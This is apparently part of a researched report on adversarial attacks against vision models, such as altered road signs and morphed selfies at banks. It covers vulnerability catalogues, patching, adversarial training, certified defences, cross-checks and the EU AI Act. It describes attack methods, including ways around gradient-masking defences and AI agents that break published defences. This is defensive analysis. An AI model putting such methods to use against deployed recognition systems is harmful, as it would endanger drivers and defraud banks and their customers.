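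They didn't think 10.0 was a sensible score and suspected that CVSS was at fault. Their suspicion is consistent with what the same formula gives for an attack on a road sign. If we classify the attack as complex and requiring physical access, and leave the other answers unchanged, the score falls to 6.8. For an app that sorts holiday photos, the damage might be negligible and the score 0. One flaw in the learning method can have almost any score, depending on the decision that follows. An assessor should therefore score the flaw in the whole system, such as "a stranger can open an account in a customer's name", and ignore any general score for neural networks.

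Spring and colleagues reviewed the rules for assigning CVE numbers and concluded that VU#425163 appeared to qualify for one. The rules call for a single number covering all affected products when nobody knows a secure way to use the underlying method, and MD5, a cryptographic method with a known weakness, already had one. But unlike MD5, which a standards body maintains, gradient descent has no owner. Partly for this reason, several people at CERT/CC preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness.

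One of the rules depends on whether an attack violates a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy for a model. The false match rate would be a poor policy for the bank because it doesn't cover pictures that a fraudster has prepared. The bank needs a policy about attacks, for instance a contract that limits the share of prepared fakes that may succeed. Exceeding that limit in a test would then be a clear breach that the supplier had to correct.

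A CVE number would matter because many procedures depend on one. US federal agencies generally take an order to patch "known" vulnerabilities to mean those in the national database, which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers. Companies use scanners that identify the version of each program and look up its flaws. A scanner can't do this for a model if the supplier doesn't disclose how it trained the model, so someone would have to record by hand which flaws affect it.

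Even with a perfect list of vulnerabilities, a bank might learn that its face matcher was vulnerable but have no patch to install. Spring and colleagues consider this possible, but don't think it would make the vulnerability's number on the list useless. The bank could still restrict what the matcher decides, or conclude that using it isn't worth the risk.

Security researchers commonly give suppliers time to prepare a fix before publishing a vulnerability, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually publish without warning suppliers. Those who want to report a weakness may also have trouble doing so. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. The sample came from lists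 of AI products such as language models and data science platforms, so the figures may not hold for carmakers or identity-checking companies. A bank can check its own supplier by asking where a researcher should send a photograph that fools the face matcher.

### How the catalogues treat such flaws now

MITRE, the US non-profit that helps run the CVE catalogue of flaws in particular products, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists the kinds of mistake behind such flaws. *CWE-1039* covers recognition software that doesn't properly detect or handle inputs made to mislead it. The entry dates from 2018, and the April 2026 version gives altered road signs as an example.

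The catalogue's current entry also lists defences, including some that transform the picture before the model processes it. In 2020, CERT/CC had rejected this kind of defence as protection against attackers who know about it, so a company that follows the catalogue's suggestions may still have the weakness.

Some flaws of this kind have CVE numbers. In April 2025, Microsoft assigned one to a flaw in Windows Hello, the face sign-in on Windows computers, and filed it under CWE-1039. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 5.1 and lists the Windows versions that contain the fix. Someone at the computer could use the flaw to pass as another person. Microsoft did not explain how, according to heise online's *Windows*, so the attack may have used a computed pattern or something much cruder.

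The number of entries under CWE-1039 is an unreliable count of attacks on image models. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a list of matching records, also includes a 2023 flaw in Cisco's network security products that let an attacker get a harmful file past a traffic inspector by sending crafted file-transfer messages. The record contains no reference to images or learned models. MITRE asks people to review cases carefully before using the category because it is so broad.

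In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that models should almost never have CVE numbers. The company says that a model fooled by an altered stop sign is doing what its parameters specify, and that the failure lies in the application, which did not detect or limit the harmful input. In NVIDIA's view, a CVE number for the model would only restate that models of this kind are open to a known type of attack, and it wouldn't identify a patch to install. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models, because users can identify the affected file and stop using it.

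The company compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database runs the commands, but the fault lies with the website for passing them on. The comparison works well for assigning responsibility but less well for fixing the problem. Programmers can reliably keep typed text separate from database commands, but nobody has a reliable way to tell an altered picture of a stop sign from an unaltered one. Application developers who are told to detect altered pictures therefore can't do so reliably.

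NVIDIA would also benefit from this rule as a developer of models, though it also sells software frameworks and would be responsible for those. The CVE programme has moved in a similar direction. At a meeting in October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that its AI working group had drafted guidance for companies releasing AI products, and that most problems arose in applications. According to Zafran, a security company, the group's early view was that an attack on a language model should generally get no CVE number if it merely evades detection, but could get one if it exposes personal data or has another conventional security consequence.

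Windows Hello fits this approach because the CVE number belongs to Windows, a product whose owner issued an update, and the consequence is a false sign-in. By the same reasoning, a picture that opens an account at the bank would qualify for a CVE number more readily than a sticker that makes a car miss a sign, even if both exploit the same property of neural networks. The lack of a CVE number for an attack on a car's sign reader is therefore very weak evidence that the reader is safe.

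### What a patch can fix

The Windows Hello update shows that a supplier can sometimes repair a face-recognition system without making its model robust. Windows had used infrared sensors, which work in the dark. According to Windows Central's *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark*, the computer now also needs a colour camera that can see the user's face. This change closed the vulnerability, but customers lost the ability to unlock their computers by face in the dark, a feature that many had probably bought the hardware for.

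In a study of disclosure policy, CSET identifies four differences between machine-learning flaws and ordinary software flaws. One is that patches for models often fix only part of the vulnerability, and they can be expensive or make the product perform worse. Since suppliers may be unable or unwilling to fix their systems completely, many systems stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. CSET compares them to Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it, when customers had to protect themselves.

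A supplier can patch a specific trick more easily than the general weakness. Suppose someone publishes a pattern that makes a car miss stop signs. The carmaker can collect pictures of it, retrain the model and check that it detects the altered signs. But an attacker can repeat the search that found the first pattern, this time on the new model, to look for another. A programmer who adds a missing password check, by contrast, stops every attack that relied on its absence. The carmaker also has to test whether the retrained model misreads signs it used to read correctly, since retraining can change how the model responds to any picture.

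CSET's other two differences apply less well to the car and the bank. The first is that a vulnerability may affect only one user, because companies often adapt models to each customer. Some products are adapted this way, but a carmaker installs the same sign reader in a whole model range, and an identity supplier may use one face matcher for many banks. The second is that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail outside the laboratory. The tests on production cars support this, since most altered signs had no effect, but the bank frauds fit it less well, since simple blended faces worked dozens of times.

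In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion about patches. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability and found that many can be only partly patched, because they arise from the data, the model's structure and the goals of training. They judged training data to be the most serious source of risk.

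The study covers generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content. It applies most directly to cars whose driving software includes a language model. A conventional sign reader or face matcher isn't generative, although it also learns from data and can inherit weaknesses from it. The count of 31 doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities a particular bank or car has, and the ranking of training data doesn't apply to the bank, where criminals have manipulated the submitted pictures.

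Companies don't need a separate security department for these risks. In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford University programme held a workshop for specialists from industry, universities and government. A majority endorsed sharing more information about attacks and experimenting with extending existing security procedures to AI. They saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws. Existing offences already cover much of the two examples here, since people can be prosecuted for interfering with a road sign or opening an account in someone else's name, whether or not they hacked a computer.

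### A hacked Jeep and an altered sign

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a laptop miles away while a reporter from *Wired* drove it on a motorway. They reached the car's entertainment system through the mobile network, replaced the software on one of its chips, and used that chip to send commands to the rest of the car. They cut the transmission on the motorway and later disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park.

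The car's manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US and sent their owners a USB stick with corrected software. The mobile network also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected cars that hadn't yet been updated. Fiat Chrysler knew of no attacks on the recalled vehicles other than the researchers' own.

An altered stop sign would affect cars much more slowly than the Jeep attack could have, because the Jeep attacker could have searched for vulnerable cars across the country remotely. If, hypothetically, 5,000 cars pass the sign each day and 2% of them have the vulnerable software, the sign can affect 100 cars a day. At that rate, it would take 38 years to reach 1.4 million cars. A council worker could also end the attack in an afternoon by replacing the sign.

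The attacker also gains much less from altering a stop sign. Miller and Valasek could choose which command to send to the Jeep and when, and could then send another. An altered sign causes one kind of error at one junction, if the attack works at all. But the carmaker has no update that protects against every such alteration. The recall made repaired Jeeps safe from that particular attack, while a car with a retrained sign reader may still misread a sign altered in a different way.

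For the car, this makes a remote software flaw the greater danger, even though it is easier to patch. The ranking could change if someone published a printable pattern that reliably fooled a popular car, because thousands of people might put up copies and cause failures in many towns at once. Each copy would still affect only the cars at its junction, and the carmaker could warn drivers or switch off the feature while it worked on a new vision model.

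Attacks on a bank's identity checks can reach further than attacks that depend on someone passing a sign, because an applicant can submit a picture from anywhere. Many banks also buy their checks from the same few suppliers, so a method that gets past one supplier's check may work at all of its clients. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO, for example, had a method on his phone for getting past Jumio, a platform that other companies also use.

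In the earlier payoff example, the fraudster made 130 euros from each of 100 applications, or 11,000 euros after the 2,000-euro set-up cost. If the supplier had 200 client banks and he sent ten applications to each, he would make 2,000 × 130 − 2,000 = 258,000 euros before any penalty. Each bank would see only ten applications, which it might not find suspicious.

The real figure would probably be lower, because banks set their own cut-offs and add their own checks, so a picture that passes at one may fail at another. The supplier is also in a better position than a carmaker to respond. If its contracts allow, it can notice the same face or background at several banks. Although reliance on one supplier makes a successful method more valuable, the supplier can usually protect every client with one update to the matcher on its own servers, without waiting for customers to install anything.

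### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers now move very quickly. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that researchers at the security company Calif found them in August with help from an AI model.

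The timeline combines *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, with Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* and TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers leak, without technical details |
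| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of a working attack by mistake, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fix, a day earlier than first planned |
| 23 October | Attackers begin a campaign that breaks into firewalls running PHP |
| 26 October | Security researchers report 25 compromised machines |

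Ten hours passed between the first named scanning tool and the scheduled patch. Not all the scans were attacks, since about a third of the traffic that Fastly stored carried labels identifying it as defensive. But the attempt on 17 October came before the flaws were public, and Amazon couldn't explain how the attacker had obtained the details.

In its *News Archive* (2026), PHP told every user to update immediately and named four corrected versions, but many didn't update. According to figures from the security company Wiz, cited by Hacktron, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. @IT's Japanese report *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) gives a much worse figure from another company, Censys, which found that 29 million of the 46 million servers it could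 assess were still vulnerable about two weeks after the release.

The two companies probably looked at different machines, and version numbers can mislead because some suppliers add a fix to old software without changing its number. Either way, a great many servers remained exposed to a flaw that already had a published fix. Even a patchable flaw can stay open for a long time. PHP's small team of maintainers had known about this one for two years without recognising how serious it was, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

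The PHP attacks were also unreliable. An attacker has to know how a server arranges data in its memory, which varies with the exact build of PHP and the other software installed. By mid-November, ITPro had reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attack may work on one server and fail on the next, just as an altered sign may fool only one make of car, so unreliability doesn't distinguish the two kinds of flaw as clearly as CSET's comparison implies.

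AI may make it easier to adapt an attack to a new target. In Hacktron's tests, leading AI models adapted the PHP attack to a new server within hours, though openly available models did not. Similar help could let an attacker adjust a picture to fool another face matcher. Defenders of image systems would then be in a harder position than PHP users, who could at least install a corrected version once it was released.

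### Are image attacks worse?

One reason to worry more about image attacks than about conventional software vulnerabilities is that a company can't install a complete fix or easily tell from a list of software versions whether it is exposed. Another is that the attacker may never break into the company's computers, so intrusion detection tools have nothing to detect. To a bank, a successful attacker looks like an ordinary new customer. Editing a photograph also takes far less technical skill than attacking a server's memory.

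An attacker who controls a server can read every customer's documents, change decisions that staff have already checked, and move on to other machines. In the October attacks, the intruders went from their first web request to lasting control of a firewall in under 15 minutes. By contrast, a fraudster who fools a face matcher gets one account. He has to prepare another picture for the next one, and the bank may close the first account as soon as money moves through it.

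Whether image attacks or software flaws pose the greater risk depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants one account in another person's name has little reason to break into the bank, because using a blended photograph is easier and has worked before. An ordinary software flaw is far more useful to someone who wants all the customers' data or wants to stop a fleet of cars. This suggests that a bank should treat image attacks as a likely source of regular losses and software flaws as a less frequent source of much larger ones. For a carmaker, software deserves more of the security budget, because a software flaw has already led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, while no criminal attack through a road sign has been recorded.

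Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of about 70,000 new CVE entries for software flaws in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) reports that more than 700 people from 70 countries had registered for a forum on finding vulnerabilities with AI. More entries don't necessarily mean software is getting worse, since AI tools find old flaws as well as new ones. But each published flaw gives attackers something to try on companies that are slow to update.

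Some conventional vulnerabilities will be in the same products that make decisions from images. Spring and colleagues mention one in TensorFlow, a widely used framework for building models. It had an ordinary CVE number, and the existing process for handling vulnerabilities could deal with it easily. The bank's system also contains an upload page, a database and software that opens image files. An intruder who reached the database might be able to mark an application as verified without submitting an image of a face.

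The same upload can carry either kind of attack. In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw in the software library that opens WebP images and warned that a working attack already existed. A specially made file could corrupt a program's memory and potentially run the attacker's code. A bank using a library with such a flaw could lose control of its server while opening a selfie, however good its face matcher was, because the attack would happen before the matcher compared anything.

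## Choosing defences and limits on what the system may decide

A bank or carmaker can make its model harder to fool, check the model's output against evidence from another source, or limit what happens when the output is wrong. The first two lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the third lowers V, the value of a success to the attacker.

### Training the model on attacks

The best-tested way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with expressing this as a min-max problem:

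min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, max, the attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the model's loss J on image x as large as possible. In the outer part, min, the developer chooses the parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training images. Developers can't solve the inner problem exactly, so they approximate the solution with repeated small gradient steps, as an attacker would.

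In the linear stop-sign model from earlier, changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 lowered the score by 1.0. A model that used only 2,000 of those pixels, with the same weights of ±0.01, could lose at most 0.2. If an unaltered stop sign still scored 0.5, this model would detect it despite any changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. But it would also ignore weak evidence in the other 8,000 pixels that might have helped in fog.

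Real robust models seem to have a similar drawback. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model on each of three standard sets of photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Image set | Largest change to any pixel value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
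|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 steps | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 steps | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 steps | 44.8% | 75.1% |

The gain is large. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists an ordinary model as 76.5% accurate on unaltered ImageNet images and 0% accurate under attack. It lists the best robust model at 58.9%, where Bunzel reports 62.1%, so a buyer shouldn't give much weight to a three-point difference between two products tested separately.

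On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design. The newest model in the collection dates from 2024, so progress may also have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere.

These figures cover only faint changes spread over the whole picture. The transfer attack on commercial vision-language models described earlier changed pixels by up to 16 steps, four times the ImageNet limit. A sticker changes a few pixels by any amount, and a morph changes a face by far more than four steps. An injected deepfake may not be an altered version of a genuine picture. Developers can use stickers or morphs in the inner problem instead, which would be more useful for our two examples. They then need to measure the result on stickers or morphs rather than rely on an ImageNet score.

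### Guarantees and what they cover

A better attack might still succeed against a model that has had adversarial training. Certified robustness rules this out for a defined set of changes by proving that none of them can alter the model's answer for a given image.

One method limits how much the model's score can change when the image changes. The size of an image change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If a change of size d can never change the score by more than K · d, an image with score f(x) keeps its label under every change smaller than |f(x)|/K. For the linear stop-sign model, K is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so a sign that scores 0.5 keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.5. An attacker who changes all 10,000 pixels equally reaches that size by changing each pixel by 0.005.

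A deep network's K is at most the product of its layers' K values. This product can be much larger than the network's true K, which makes the certified distance too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that preserve distances, which keeps the product close to the true K. The largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, gave correct and certified answers for 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model. The LipNeXt model's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 41.0%.

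A distance of 1 is very small. An attacker who spreads it evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels can change each value by only about two thirds of one brightness step. Turning one colour in a single pixel from fully off to fully on uses the whole distance, so even a tiny sticker exceeds it.

Randomised smoothing is an alternative that works with almost any model. The system classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and takes a vote. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified distance as

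r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and the system has to run the model many times for each picture.

Cullen and colleagues argue that people misread robustness certificates. A certificate guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change its label. The label may still be wrong, or someone may already have tampered with the image. For example, a fraudster's morph that scores comfortably above the bank's cut-off could get a certificate. Attackers who can see the certificates also learn where not to look for adversarial examples, so a bank should keep its certificates private.

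### A guarantee against stickers

For the car, a guarantee against stickers is more relevant. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, covers parts of the picture with masks and checks whether the answer changes. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Their 36 overlapping square masks are arranged so that wherever a single square sticker covering up to 2.4% of the picture appears, at least one mask hides it completely.

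The system classifies the picture under each mask. If the answers disagree, it accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same under every possible second mask. If the model reads the sign correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, a wrong answer caused by the sticker can't pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the sticker. Researchers can therefore certify a test image by trying all 666 on the unaltered sign.

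With an ordinary model, the method certified only 4.8% of test images. The masks that hide a sticker can also hide the number, and without their digits, 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same. With a smaller network, the method certified none of 651 speed-limit images. When Saxena and colleagues trained the larger model on masked signs, the certified share rose to 60.0%. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7% with the defence running, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary model without it.

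This is a real improvement, but it gives only limited reason to trust a car. The guarantee covers one square sticker, while the best-known altered stop sign had several. The tests used only digital stickers, and the defence assumes that a detector has already found the sign.

The amount of computation a defence needs also matters. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) lists real-time operation, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and efficient use of resources as criteria for judging defences. At 30 frames a second, 666 classifications per frame come to about 20,000 a second for each sign in view. The system needs all of them only when the classification changes with the mask, but an attacker could cause this on purpose.

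### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Saxena and colleagues also attacked their system with stickers computed against the model without its defence, and it still read 85.7% of the signs correctly. An attacker who knew about the masks would design stickers to exploit them, and might do better. The 60.0% figure is lower but holds against every sticker of the permitted size, so it is the one to rely on.

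Many published defences have failed because they were never tested by someone who knew how they worked. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective, in *AutoAdvExBench*. *Auto-ART* reports that the developers of AutoAttack re-tested over 50 defended models and often found robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

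Defences often hide the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a bank might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before matching faces. Tiny changes to most pixels then have no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack stops immediately. The developer concludes that the matcher is robust. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, or use another model to compute the altered image. CERT/CC rejected such defences for this reason in its 2020 note.

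Testers should therefore get the full design, including any secret preprocessing, and enough time to build an attack around it. Building such an attack used to require scarce experts. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of real defences by itself, and agents have improved greatly since then. Because agents can now do some of this work, suppliers have less excuse for skipping the test and attackers need less skill.

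### Evidence the attacker doesn't control

A second source helps only to the extent that it fails separately from the first. If two checks each fail against 10% of attacks, the chance that an attack beats both is

0.10 × q

where q is the chance that it beats the second check, given that it beat the first. If the checks are independent, q is 10% and the attack beats both 1% of the time. If one trick defeats both, q might be 90%, and it beats both 9% of the time. Over 50 independent attempts, a fraudster would then have a 99% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% if the checks were independent.

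A supplier can measure q by collecting the attacks that beat one check and finding what fraction also beat the other. Two face matchers trained on similar photographs will probably have a high q, because a morph of two people's faces resembles both of them whichever matcher is used. A face matcher and a cryptographic signature should have a much lower q.

For the bank, the best such source is the chip in a passport or modern identity card, which stores the holder's details and portrait with a digital signature from the issuing country. The bank's app unlocks the chip using details printed on the document and reads it through the phone's wireless reader. The app then sends the data to the bank, which verifies the signature with the country's public certificate. Changing even one pixel of the stored portrait makes this check fail. A forger would need the country's secret signing key to get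 around it, however good image editing becomes.

A signature alone doesn't show that the chip is present, because someone could copy the signed data and resend it. Many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves them. The bank sends a random number, and only the original chip can give the right reply. The bank should use this test wherever the document supports it.

Chip reading would probably have prevented much of the fraud at ABN AMRO. The man worked partly from copies of identity documents, and a copy has no chip. His pasted portraits and blended passport photos would also have failed a check against the signed portrait on the chip.

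The chip doesn't prove who is holding the phone, so the face match, the liveness check and the injection detector still have to stop a thief with a stolen passport. If the passport office accepted a morphed photograph, the chip holds that photograph with the country's valid signature. Partly for this reason, Germany has required digital photographs since May 2025, either taken at the office or sent securely by a photographer.

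Some honest customers have a phone or document that doesn't support chip reading. A bank will want an alternative for them, but fraudsters will use it too. The bank can set tighter limits on accounts opened this way until the customer provides more evidence of identity, such as a payment from an existing account in the same name. The reliability of that evidence depends on how well the other bank checked the customer's identity.

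Lidar and radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign, but the car can check the camera's reading against a stored map. If the camera reads 85 mph where the map has 35, the car can keep to 35. Always choosing the lower number isn't enough, because a poster that produces a false 5 km/h limit would still slow the car. If the camera reads a large, unexpected drop in the limit, the car could slow gradually while it looks for a second sign or roadworks. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even when the camera doesn't detect one, which defeats most attacks that hide signs.

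A car can't rely on its map alone, because the map may be out of date and may not be independent of the cameras. If a carmaker updates the map from its cars' camera reports, an altered sign that enough cars misread could change the map, which would then match the misreading. The carmaker should require confirmation from a road authority or a different kind of camera before such a change takes effect.

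### Limiting what one error can do

Limits on consequences work even against attacks nobody has thought of. In the earlier payoff example, the bank had to reject 92% of the fraudster's applications to make him break even. It could achieve the same result without improving the face matcher by cutting the value of each account to him from 500 euros to 133.

A bank could, for instance, limit outgoing payments from a new account to a low amount and hold incoming money from strangers for a few days. Fraudsters typically send stolen money on as soon as it arrives, so even a short hold gives the victim and the bank time to notice the theft. Honest customers waiting for a first salary would find this annoying, and the bank would lose some of them.

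Patient fraudsters can wait for the limits to expire. Others can open more accounts, and 47 accounts limited to 100 euros a day each can still move 4,700 euros a day. The bank should lift limits in response to evidence, such as a regular salary or a successful chip reading, rather than after a fixed time. It should also apply a combined limit to accounts that share a phone, an address or a selfie background.

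Speed is the obvious thing to limit for the car. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 15 metres at 30 mph needs about 7 at 20 mph. Approaching a junction more slowly gives the car time to respond to a sign it detects late. The redesigned stop-sign attack described earlier also worked far less often at 25 mph than at 35.

The carmaker can also give a sign less authority than an obstacle. The car shouldn't accelerate to a newly read speed limit until the driver confirms it, a rule that would have stopped McAfee's 85 mph trick. An unexpected stop sign could trigger gentle braking at first, slowing the car by about 4 or 5 mph each second, so that the driver behind can react. The car could still use emergency braking for pedestrians and vehicles. If the stop sign is real, gentle braking may leave the car over the line, so the manufacturer has to test this safety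 trade-off.

Logging reduces the harm from attacks that go unnoticed at first. If the bank keeps the submitted pictures, scores and software versions, it can search old applications when investigators discover a new trick. A carmaker can save a few seconds of video whenever the camera and map disagree, then compare what different models of car read at the same place. If only one model misreads a sign, the sign is worth inspecting. Stored selfies are also valuable to thieves, so the bank should keep them only as long as it needs them, and separately from its other data.

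### What human reviewers can catch

Human review is the most common fallback, but people are bad at judging unfamiliar faces. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. They were right 48% of the time, which is about chance. A second group, which received training and feedback, reached 59%. The generator used in the study is now old, so today's fakes are unlikely to be easier to spot.

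Experience may not make people much better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare a live person with a photograph. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students on a further matching task, although some officers were very accurate. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) found that people commonly accepted morphs, but accepted far fewer after brief training.

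A bank can't calculate the combined risk by multiplying its face matcher's error rate by the human reviewers' 14% error rate. The attacks that get past the matcher are the ones that look most like the document's owner, so reviewers are likely to wrongly accept well over 14% of them.

Reviewers can still help a lot if the bank gives them a suitable task, such as looking for contradictions like the one at ABN AMRO. They can also telephone the applicant or notice that three applicants appear in the same kitchen. The bank should select reviewers by testing them, train them on morphs, and send them some randomly chosen approvals as well as doubtful cases, because a good fake may get a confident score. In the car, review takes longer than the two seconds available, so it is useful only after the decision.

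### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

If cross-checks and limits achieve this much, a company may not need a robust model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most don't. Their cost model favours robustness on purpose: every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and a the share of decisions that are attacks. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

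z < a · A

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of decisions, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel found a loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet, which would be justified only if attacks made up at least about 9% of all decisions. Raff and colleagues report that robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard training.

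They recommend cheaper measures first. A company can require something costly to fake before it lets anyone use the model, add rules written by people, retrain often enough that prepared attacks stop working, and carefully audit random decisions to estimate a. For the Chinese tax fraud, which they put at $77 million, they suggest fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. They make an exception for governments and for banks, where high rewards attract constant attacks, and for companies whose models are built into other companies' products.

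The assumption that an error does equal harm whatever its cause fits the car fairly well, since running a stop sign is just as dangerous whether dirt or an attacker hid it. Even if somebody had altered one in every million signs a car passes, which is far more than anyone has documented, the carmaker could justify losing only about one correct reading in a million to a defence. An attacker might choose junctions where errors do 100 times the usual damage, but this raises the acceptable loss only to about one in 10,000. A sign reader that lost several percentage points of accuracy would injure more people than it protected. The argument of Raff and colleagues therefore holds for the car, unless robustness can be had with almost no loss of accuracy. However, carmakers put the model in every car they sell, so a determined attacker can extract it and attack it with full knowledge of how it works.

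At the bank, errors don't cost the same. If c is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

c · a · (A − z) = (1 − a) · z

With A at 95%, z at 8.5 points and attacks in 1% of applications, a robust matcher is worthwhile only if c is at least about 10. ABN AMRO's compensation came to about 280 euros per account. If turning away an honest customer costs a bank 50 euros (an invented figure), c is 280/50, or 5.6, and the robust matcher isn't worthwhile. If attacks rise to 3% of applications, c needs to be only about 3, so the matcher becomes worthwhile. The formula treats the attack rate, a, as fixed, but the bank can't, because fraudsters share methods that work and a weak check can therefore lead to more attacks.

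Raff and colleagues are right to treat banks as an exception, but a matcher hardened against faint pixel changes would do little against the morphs, pasted portraits and injected video that criminals use. A bank should spend first on chip reading, account limits and checks for links between applications, then on training its models against the fakes it receives. Robustness to computed pixel changes becomes more important as those measures block easier attacks. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest option eventually if companies neglect the threat.

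### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to cause errors. The article sets no minimum accuracy on such inputs.

EU legislators postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards on how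 providers can comply.

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't directly cover either of our examples. Annex III includes biometrics but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the bank's selfie check. An AI system that assesses the same customer's creditworthiness would be covered. A bank that also searches the selfie against pictures of known fraudsters should get separate legal advice, because that search has another purpose. The bank still has duties under anti-money-laundering law.

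Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the part of Annex I that covers cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The more immediate obligation is UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which the EU has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run an audited system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its countermeasures, and keep monitoring for attacks after sale. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors but not altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so an assessor can reasonably ask to see their analysis of false signs. The US doesn't apply the regulation, so manufacturers that sell only there don't have to follow it.

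### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can apply these questions to either system, in this order:

1. What is the worst thing the system can do after one false reading, and how much would an attacker gain from it?
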